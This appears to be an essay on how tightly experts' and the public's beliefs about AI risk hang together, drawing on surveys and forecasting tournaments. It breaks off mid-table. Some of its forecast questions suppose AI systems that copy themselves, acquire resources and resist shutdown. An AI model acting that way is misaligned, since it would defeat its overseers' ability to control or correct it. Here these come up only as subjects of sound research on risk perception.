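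Nobody seems to have published a test of whether experts' opinions about AI risk are more tightly bound than the public's. In the closest study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public.

### The nearest comparison

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, dividing society or destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 for how likely they were, how risky for the respondent personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers then averaged each person's ratings on each question and correlated the averages.

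| Pair of ratings | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood and usefulness | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and overall value | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Risk and usefulness | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Usefulness and overall value | 0.71 | 0.87 |

By two measures, the experts' opinions are no more tightly connected than the public's. The average of the six correlations, ignoring sign, is 0.39 for the experts and 0.44 for the public. The first dimension accounts for about 54% of the variance among the experts and 63% among the public.

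But the two groups connect different things. The public's correlations are much higher than the experts' for the three pairs among risk, usefulness and value. Someone who generally likes or distrusts AI can answer all three questions from that feeling, much as Converse's voters could answer several questions from their feelings about one visible group. Usefulness and overall value are also nearly the same question. The experts' correlations are higher between forecasts and judgments of usefulness or value. Experts who expected more of the scenarios to happen tended to rate them as more useful and more positive, while the public barely connected the two. This looks a little more like what Converse found among politicians, whose opinions were connected across separate subjects.

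The comparison has several weaknesses. Someone who happened to be shown mostly frightening scenarios would score high on risk and low on usefulness whatever her general outlook, which inflates some of the correlations in both groups. The experts answered in English, although most lived in Germany, and the public answered in German. The researchers found their experts through their own contacts and recent publications, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having only basic knowledge of AI or as well informed.

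On a scale from −100% to 100%, experts rated the likelihood that AI destroys humanity at −76% on average, and the public rated it at −20%. The survey also can't show whether people who expect this tend to expect humans to lose control of AI, because too few respondents rated both scenarios. Each respondent had about a 4% chance of being assigned both, or (15/71) × (14/70), so only about 5 experts and 46 members of the public would have rated both.

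### One panel, three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to the right design because it puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, whom the organizers chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They have answered a new survey roughly every month since June 2025, and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

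Because forecasters give a range as well as a central estimate on many questions, Murphy and colleagues could divide the variation in experts' forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between the two central estimates is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total. The panel's figures were almost the same, at 49% for uncertainty and 51% for disagreement. As an example of the disagreement, a quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

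Measuring constraint requires some disagreement, because a correlation can't be calculated when everyone gives the same answer. But the 51% comes from calculations made one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether the experts with high forecasts on one question also had high forecasts on the others.

The groups' typical answers can differ widely, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks, the panel's ninth wave, shows. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, the Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, which for 2050 were 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress.

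The large gap between the experts' median of 62% and the public's 35% is irrelevant to constraint. If every expert halved their estimate, the experts' median would fall to 31%, below the public's, but the correlations between this answer and their other answers would not change.

A researcher could learn much more from the individual answers. The ninth wave also covered losses from cybercrime, democratic countries becoming authoritarian, and governments restricting the release of an AI system. With the harm event and the catastrophe, that makes five subjects, so a researcher could calculate ten correlations, one for each pair, separately for experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. If their answers to the risk questions also differ little, combining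 these professions would add little to the experts' correlations.

The researcher would have to leave out some pairs of questions. The chance of a catastrophe from any cause includes the chance of one caused by AI, so anyone who gives AI a 10% chance must give at least 10% to the total. People also differ in how they use probabilities, and someone who gives high numbers to every unlikely event will seem to have connected beliefs. The researcher could check for this habit with a few questions unrelated to AI. Rank correlations would be safer than ordinary ones, because when most people answer 1% or less, one person who answers 80% can greatly change an ordinary correlation.

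The separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress are especially useful because they distinguish how dangerous an expert thinks rapid progress would be from how likely she thinks it is. Her overall probability of catastrophe depends on both. If these two judgments correlate across experts, then experts connect the pace of AI with its danger in a way that the laws of probability don't require. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it could also show whether their forecasts move together over time.

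### How the public's opinions fit together

Surveys that cover only the public show that people who worry about one effect of AI usually worry about others. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) found four classes of American adults using nine survey questions from August 2024. Six were about specific concerns: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and job losses. The other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

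| Class | Share | Usual answer on the six concerns | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 65% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No usual answer, often little concern | Views divided |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 67% |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans don't organize their views along a single scale from low to high concern. The classes differ in some other ways, but on the six concerns, three of them look very much like successive steps on such a scale. The method assumes that answers are unrelated within each class, and this assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. That would be expected if the classes were slices of a continuous scale, but people who tend to choose the same option all the way down a list would produce a similar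 result.

People's concerns about AI were much more weakly associated with their views on regulation than with one another. Rafe and colleagues measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.33 to 0.45 for pairs of concerns, but only 0.09 to 0.17 for a concern paired with the question on regulation. These coefficients aren't comparable with Converse's gammas or the correlations for experts. The table also shows almost no difference in support for more regulation between people who were "very" concerned and those who were "extremely" concerned. The public's views on whether AI is worrying therefore seem fairly consistent, but only loosely connected to views about what to do.

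One possible reason is that Americans have had no party position on AI to learn. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI was not a polarized issue among 2,519 adults it surveyed in October 2025, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to consider the public's interests. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that political ideology predicted people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. In the four-class analysis, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the most alarmed class, but so were people with more liberal views.

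The pattern outside the United States is similar. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI, then compared whether people in each profile thought AI was good or bad for humanity. They concluded that "no profile is an AI camp". Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% in a profile of religious traditionalists to 62% in one of secular individualists. Differences between the profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08.

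Broader beliefs still help predict people's opinions of AI. Given one randomly chosen person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, a statistical model that used hundreds of answers from the same survey could tell which was which 77% of the time. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better. But the 11 profiles combined opinions on so many subjects that this belief had little influence on which profile a person belonged to. The study is good evidence that the public's opinion of AI isn't part of a wide political belief system. But it used only one question about AI, so it can't show how opinions about different aspects of AI are related.

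Many people also see both large risks and large benefits in AI. *Whose AI?* (2022) grouped 2,700 Americans by the risks and benefits they expected from AI, and 28.5% expected a lot of both. A later study by Bao, Calice and Brossard compared the public with 2,352 AI scientists. It found that 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public were in this ambivalent group, according to the summary in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Many more scientists expected large benefits, so more of them would have combined these with large risks even if the connection between risk and benefit was just as strong in both groups.

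### Present harms and extinction

Some people who argue about AI professionally treat concern about extinction as competing with concern about present harms. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, write that the field of AI safety has put speculative long-term risks ahead of more immediate and unequally distributed ones. If most people thought this way, those who worried more about extinction would worry less about bias or lost jobs.

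The American survey shows no such rivalry among the six concerns it covered, which did not include extinction. People in the most alarmed class were extremely concerned about all six. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this rivalry more directly in survey experiments published in 2025, using news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

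So the public, unlike some professionals who debate the two concerns, doesn't seem to treat them as opposed. This fits Converse's view that people learn from elites which opinions exclude each other. Most of the public may not have followed this argument closely enough to learn that it has two sides. Another possible explanation is that the professionals are competing for research money and governments' attention, which are limited, while a survey respondent can worry about both concerns at once.

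### What researchers worry about most

For a University College London (UCL) survey in June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

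The 3.4% figure for existential risk leaves out related worries, because the researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, the largest of which had only about a tenth of them. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, since some answers were in more than one category. Respondents also gave their main worry rather than a probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably name misinformation, which she can already see. The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

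The survey also contains some evidence about constraint. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't. The correlations are only about 0.1 and −0.2 despite the large ratios, partly because so few people gave either answer, so knowing that a researcher considers AGI inevitable would rarely help predict her main worry.

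Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, by contrast, experts who wanted AGI sooner were less worried. Both results could be true if some believers in AGI are alarmed by it and a larger number are excited by it. These two groups would then be separate belief publics in Veerman's sense.

### Who counts as the elite?

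Converse's elites were people professionally or intensely engaged with a subject, so the answer depends on the subject. If it is AI, everyone in the UCL survey belongs to the elite. If it is the risk of an AI catastrophe, the elite may be no more than a few thousand people who write, argue or make policy about that risk for a living. Most AI researchers would then be closer to a mass public. Few of them name this risk as their main worry, and Field's results suggest that many have not followed the debate closely.

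Most of the academics Brauner and colleagues surveyed were not specialists in catastrophic risk, so their loosely connected opinions don't count against Converse's theory. LEAP's experts are more prominent, but many of them work on economics or computer science rather than risk.

A large survey could also hide a small elite whose opinions are closely linked. Suppose 5% of AI researchers follow the debate closely and their opinions on two questions correlate at 0.6, while the opinions of the other 95% correlate at 0.1. If both groups have the same averages and the same spread of answers, the overall correlation will be 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.13. A reader who saw only that figure could conclude that AI researchers' opinions on the subject were barely connected.

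Surveying only well-known debaters would create the opposite problem. Journalists and conference organizers often invite people because they will argue one side clearly, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe but wants faster development anyway may get fewer invitations. A sample of these debaters would show tight constraint partly because people with mixed opinions had been filtered out. Converse's politicians had been through a similar filter, since parties choose their candidates.

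Sampling only people who work on AI safety would leave out the professional skeptics. The narrower range of opinion would also weaken the correlations, as it may have done in the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers.

A better survey would recruit AI researchers of every kind and ask how much they read, write and argue about catastrophic risk, as well as how much they have published on AI. If Converse's account applies, opinions should be more strongly correlated among researchers who engage more with catastrophic risk, while the amount they have published on AI should matter much less.

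## When experts change one belief about AI, do the others follow?

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would measure only static constraint, which can't establish whether their beliefs depend on one another. Suppose four researchers rate two statements, that AI systems will resist being switched off and that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each researcher gives both statements the same score, and the four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the correlation is 1. New test results then lead everyone to raise the first score by a point and leave the second unchanged. Adding the same number to every answer to the first statement doesn't affect the correlation, so static constraint is still perfect even though the second belief did not follow the first.

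Coppock and Green also describe the opposite case, a population in which two opinions are almost uncorrelated but information that raises one raises the other by the same amount in everybody. The second opinion follows the first, and the correlation again stays the same.

Hardly anyone has tried to change one of AI experts' beliefs and watch the others, so the best experiments are about American politics.

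### Moving one political opinion

Coppock and Green looked for interventions that bear directly on one opinion but not on another. If only the first opinion changes, the change did not spread to the second through a belief system. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have affected the second opinion directly.

In their largest study, people read either nothing or one of four newspaper opinion pieces arguing for libertarian policies on transport funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans and the regulation of Wall Street. All four pieces criticized government waste or interference in markets, so a reader persuaded that the government wastes money on railways might also have come to doubt its hospitals for veterans. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. The study used two samples of the public, recruited through the online survey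 platforms Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance.

| | Elites | Mechanical Turk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,181 | 3,001 | 2,524 |
| Average correlation between questions on different topics | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Effect on the article's own topic (standard deviations) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
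| Effect on the other topics (standard deviations) | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.02 |
| Effect on other topics as a share of the effect on the article's own | 6.4% | 0.8% | −9.4% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | −25.7% to 26.2% | −8.1% to 8.7% | −24% to 5% |

Across the three samples, the articles moved opinions on other topics 1.4% as much as they moved opinions on their own topics. Only 9 of the 144 separate effects on other topics were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 7. Interviews ten days and a month later showed no sign of a delayed shift in opinions on the other topics.

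The elites matter most for a comparison with AI researchers, and the result for them is less clear than the pooled figure suggests. If a change in one opinion carried over to another in proportion to their correlation, an article that moved elites' opinions on its own topic by one standard deviation would move their other opinions by about 0.22 standard deviations, or 22% as much. The confidence interval includes 22%. But noise in the answers means the true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.22, which would put the prediction close to the edge of the interval or just outside it. The experiment is good evidence that elites' opinions don't move in lockstep, but it can't rule out a weaker connection.

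Two further studies used topics that seem more closely related. In one, Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. When they specified employers with deeply held religious convictions, agreement rose by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points when they repeated the study. Answers to later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer barely changed, apart from a small shift in the opposite direction on one question in the repeat. But the extra words also changed the meaning of the hiring question. Someone can make an exception for religious employers without changing her mind about anything, and then there would be no reason for her other opinions to change.

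The other study repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people a graph of American income inequality. Changing the scale of the vertical axis made the rise look steep or slight. The share of people who believed inequality had risen was higher with the steep version, by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the repeat. Support for the view that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repeat, neither statistically significant. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.10, just short of significance. Since only about a quarter of people changed their belief about inequality, a fall of 0.10 overall could mean a fall of about 0.4 among them. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no dynamic constraint to a fair amount of it.

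Coppock and Green also acknowledge that the people who are easiest to persuade may be the ones whose opinions are least connected, so the experiments may have missed constraint in people who didn't change their minds. They mention one exception, a study in which canvassers' conversations with voters about transgender rights changed opinions on gay rights as well.

If elites don't adjust their other opinions when one changes, their opinions may fit together because other people demand consistency. Coppock and Green found respondents who wanted smaller government with fewer services but also more spending on education, and pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them. They then asked everyone about five other areas of spending and combined the answers into a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). The challenged respondents scored 0.17 lower than the others in one sample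 and 0.15 lower in the other. Politicians who contradict their party's usual line often hear this kind of criticism. A researcher who tells colleagues that AGI is close but harmless may hear it too, although nobody has tested whether it affects researchers in the same way.

In the nearest experiment on AI experts, Field found no significant shift in respondents' ratings after they read a short passage about AI. Because the reading didn't measurably change any belief, the experiment couldn't show whether other beliefs would have followed. Only some respondents read any one passage, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one that newspaper articles had on political elites. People who answer the same questions twice in one sitting may also repeat their first answers to seem consistent.

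### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Much longer discussions have also changed few minds. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months of 2022 in a tournament that rewarded them for sharing their best arguments about threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's views. Some readers of the early results suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with one another enough, or that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI.

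The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project at length, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. It chose people who disagreed strongly, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

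The participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they debated online and held video calls in pairs, each with one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, mainly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six cited the rapid growth in government and public reaction to AI after GPT-4 was released in March. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, and the other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three cases are the closest the project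 came to observing dynamic constraint directly, because the participants said they had changed their minds about how society would respond and then about the danger.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. They found little evidence that the groups had misunderstood each other. When each side listed the other's best arguments at the end, the lists largely matched what the other side had written. This shows that participants had engaged with the other side's arguments, though it doesn't prove that they fully understood them.

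Opponents in other fields also seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What would change their minds?

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which here meant events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. From about 250 ideas, the organizers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organizers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

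Rosenberg and colleagues don't use Converse's vocabulary, but these conditional forecasts can be read as a measure of dynamic constraint. They show how far a person expects one belief to move when another becomes settled. To illustrate a fairly informative crux, the organizers imagine a participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%:

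25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

A yes would lower her estimate by 18.8 points and a no would raise it by 4.7. These changes must be equal when weighted by their probabilities (0.2 × 18.8 = 0.8 × 4.7 = 3.76), because if she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should already have raised it.

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is:

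uncertainty = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. The imagined participant's uncertainty is 0.562 at her current forecast of 25%, and would be 0.232 at 6.2% or 0.608 at 29.7%. After she learns the answer, it will average 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533, which is about 5% less than now. That reduction is typical of the concerned group, where the median participant's best crux was expected to reduce uncertainty by 5.3%. Among the skeptics, the median was 9.5%.

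These percentages depend on how strongly a person connects the crux with the risk and on how likely she thinks the crux is. Only the first is dynamic constraint. One crux was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be ten times higher if this happened, but the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance. So the skeptics expected to learn little from the answer, even though they connected the two beliefs strongly.

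The estimates for "yes" and "no" show the connections more directly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
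| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each figure is a group's median, so the two figures in a pair may come from different people. Even so, the groups connect the risk with different things. The concerned participants' estimates depend heavily on whether researchers can solve the alignment problem, but the median skeptic's estimate doesn't. The skeptics would change their estimates in response to demonstrations of dangerous behavior and progress in lethal technology. Neither group's median estimate depends on economic growth of 4%, although people often discuss growth as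 a sign of how powerful AI is becoming.

For both groups, the most informative crux that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were not planning to copy their peers. If researchers a person trusts become less worried, they have probably seen evidence that would also persuade her. News about the other side's experts has less effect. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers said the outcome wouldn't affect their estimates at all.

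This is also why some cruxes would push the groups further apart. One concerned participant put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A skeptic at 0.0000001% would keep the same estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the gap would most likely widen.

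The question about ARC Evals was expected to reduce the disagreement between the groups the most. In the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the skeptic would hardly change their estimate. If evaluators don't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaging the two participants' odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find them, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, roughly one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the organizers used to measure disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35%. Most of it would come from concerned participants becoming less worried after years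 without the warning signs they expected.

Answers to another question, about a longer period, show how dynamic constraint can exist without a static correlation. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some of those who would be reassured thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, while some of those who would be more worried saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Most participants therefore connected growth with risk, but a survey of people like them could find no correlation because the connections run in opposite directions.

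### Can people predict their own changes of mind?

A conditional forecast is a prediction about how one's own beliefs would change, and it may be wrong. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would have little effect on their risk estimates. Yet during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this looks inconsistent. Here, participants' beliefs seem to have been more closely connected than they had realized.

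Some of the conditional forecasts were also unstable. The organizers asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk rose to 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version it fell to 17%, perhaps because some participants considered how strongly governments would react. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

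Participants also seem to have considered what else would probably be true if the event happened. For example, someone might become more worried on hearing that the United States had passed strict AI laws, even if she thought the laws would help, because something frightening had presumably led Congress to pass them. Her answer would show that she connects the two beliefs, but not that she thinks regulation is dangerous.

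### Deeper differences

The cruxes for 2030 explained little of the disagreement, but they may have missed stronger connections. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100, and the participants may not have thought of the best questions. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise, since a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 1%. Finally, the organizers asked about one event at a time, and someone who wouldn't change her mind after any single surprise might do so after three.

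The groups agreed more about the long term than their headline estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. This forecast evidently does little to determine how dangerous a person thinks AI is. The groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

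| When the first very bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long delay because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about speed. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and several participants stressed that their numbers were speculative.

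Expectations about speed were part of a broader difference in outlook. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought usually fail in a complicated world.

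Both groups could nevertheless apply the same reasoning about long chains of events and reach opposite conclusions. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each also with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 97%. One concerned participant called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A person's choice between them could affect her forecasts on many questions at once, much like the broad premises that Converse called crowning postures.

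No event on the list for 2030 would directly show that multi-step arguments are unreliable or that the world changes slowly. A person could therefore revise many smaller beliefs about AI without changing these premises. If she came to distrust long arguments, her views on goals, control and extinction might all change together. The project can't show whether this would happen, because nobody's basic outlook visibly changed. Rosenberg and colleagues also inferred the differences in outlook from what participants wrote and said, rather than measuring them separately. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, whose habit of starting from historical averages may come from their general forecasting experience rather than from anything about AI.

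### Have estimates of risk moved with timelines?

The three participants' responses to the reaction to GPT-4 suggest that real events can reveal dynamic constraint where arguments don't. A large panel that answers the same questions repeatedly could show how common this is. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has begun to repeat some questions, but not yet the ones needed to measure this.

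In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Some individual forecasts changed much more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

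A test of dynamic constraint needs data on individual changes like those, but they are changes in how experts rated AI's importance, not in their timelines or estimates of risk. An expert could move AI from level 8 to level 9 because she expects it to cure more diseases. Panelists did give dates for AGI in the same wave, and the median expert who assumed that AGI would arrive this century expected it in 2050, but there are no earlier answers to compare with these. The panel answered questions about catastrophe in the following wave, so the published results can't show whether estimates of risk moved when timelines did.

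The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On May 8, during the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching the forecast with more than seven months to go. If the panelists had given AGI dates and estimates of catastrophe both before and after that result, the Institute could have checked whether those who moved their dates earlier also raised their estimates of catastrophe. Even then, the result might have changed both estimates directly, without one change causing the other.

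LEAP could also compare what people said they would do with what they did. Suppose an expert shares the panel's median estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid), thinks slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall estimate should be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a year of rapid progress leads her to raise that chance to 40%, her overall estimate should rise to 5.2%. If it stays at 3.6%, either she no longer thinks rapid progress is so dangerous, or she has changed one belief without adjusting the other.

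## How much of the bundling follows from the arguments themselves?

The rules of probability connect an expert's forecast of rapid progress with her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If AI researchers reasoned consistently from a few disputed premises, their opinions would cluster even if they had no influence on one another.

Converse thought logic explained little of the bundling in politics, because it constrains only people who consider the relevant beliefs together. In his example, American adults who favored more welfare services also tended to be the most in favor of cutting taxes, even if that meant postponing important projects. Someone who doesn't mind a deficit can want both, so this is only weak evidence of inconsistency. By contrast, a legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets would usually oppose more welfare.

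### Bringing beliefs together

The psychologist William McGuire tested what happens when people think about connected beliefs. He scattered the statements from a few syllogisms (arguments of the form "every A is B, every B is C, so every A is C") through a long questionnaire for students, without telling them that any of the statements were connected. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers to those statements were more consistent.

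McGuire called this the Socratic effect. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, describe later experiments that tested it with probabilities. If A is a premise and C is a conclusion that depends on it, a consistent person's beliefs satisfy:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

People rated the likelihood of each statement from 0 to 10, and the formula typically predicted their rating of the conclusion to within half a point. When Rosen and Wyer questioned people twice, a week apart, the second set of ratings fitted the formula better. In *Down the Garden Path*, Kardes, Cronley and colleagues found a similar improvement in beliefs about consumer products, especially when people didn't know the brand well.

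Question order also affects consistency. Henninger and Wyer found that people who rated the premises first were consistent from the start, while people who rated the conclusion first became more consistent only by the second session. AI researchers would therefore probably show tighter constraint in a survey if the questions about goals and off switches came before the P(doom) question rather than after it. The effect may not hold across a field as international as AI research, since Norenzayan and Kim found it among Western participants but not Asian ones.

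Nobody can check all their beliefs against one another. A set of 100 statements has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, and *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (2004) estimates that checking them at a million a second would take more than 40 quadrillion years. It suggests that people keep their beliefs in separate sets, so contradictions between sets can survive. For example, an AI researcher might think about her own models every day but about human extinction only when answering a survey.

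### One disputed premise

Suppose Ines, Viktor and their colleague Tomas agree about everything except q, the probability that advanced AI will have its own goals. All three think that AI with goals would have an 80% chance of resisting shutdown and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI without goals, they put these chances at 10% and 1%. Their overall estimates are then:

probability that it resists shutdown = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

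probability that it causes a catastrophe = 0.3q + 0.01(1 − q)

| | AI has its own goals (q) | It resists shutdown | It causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
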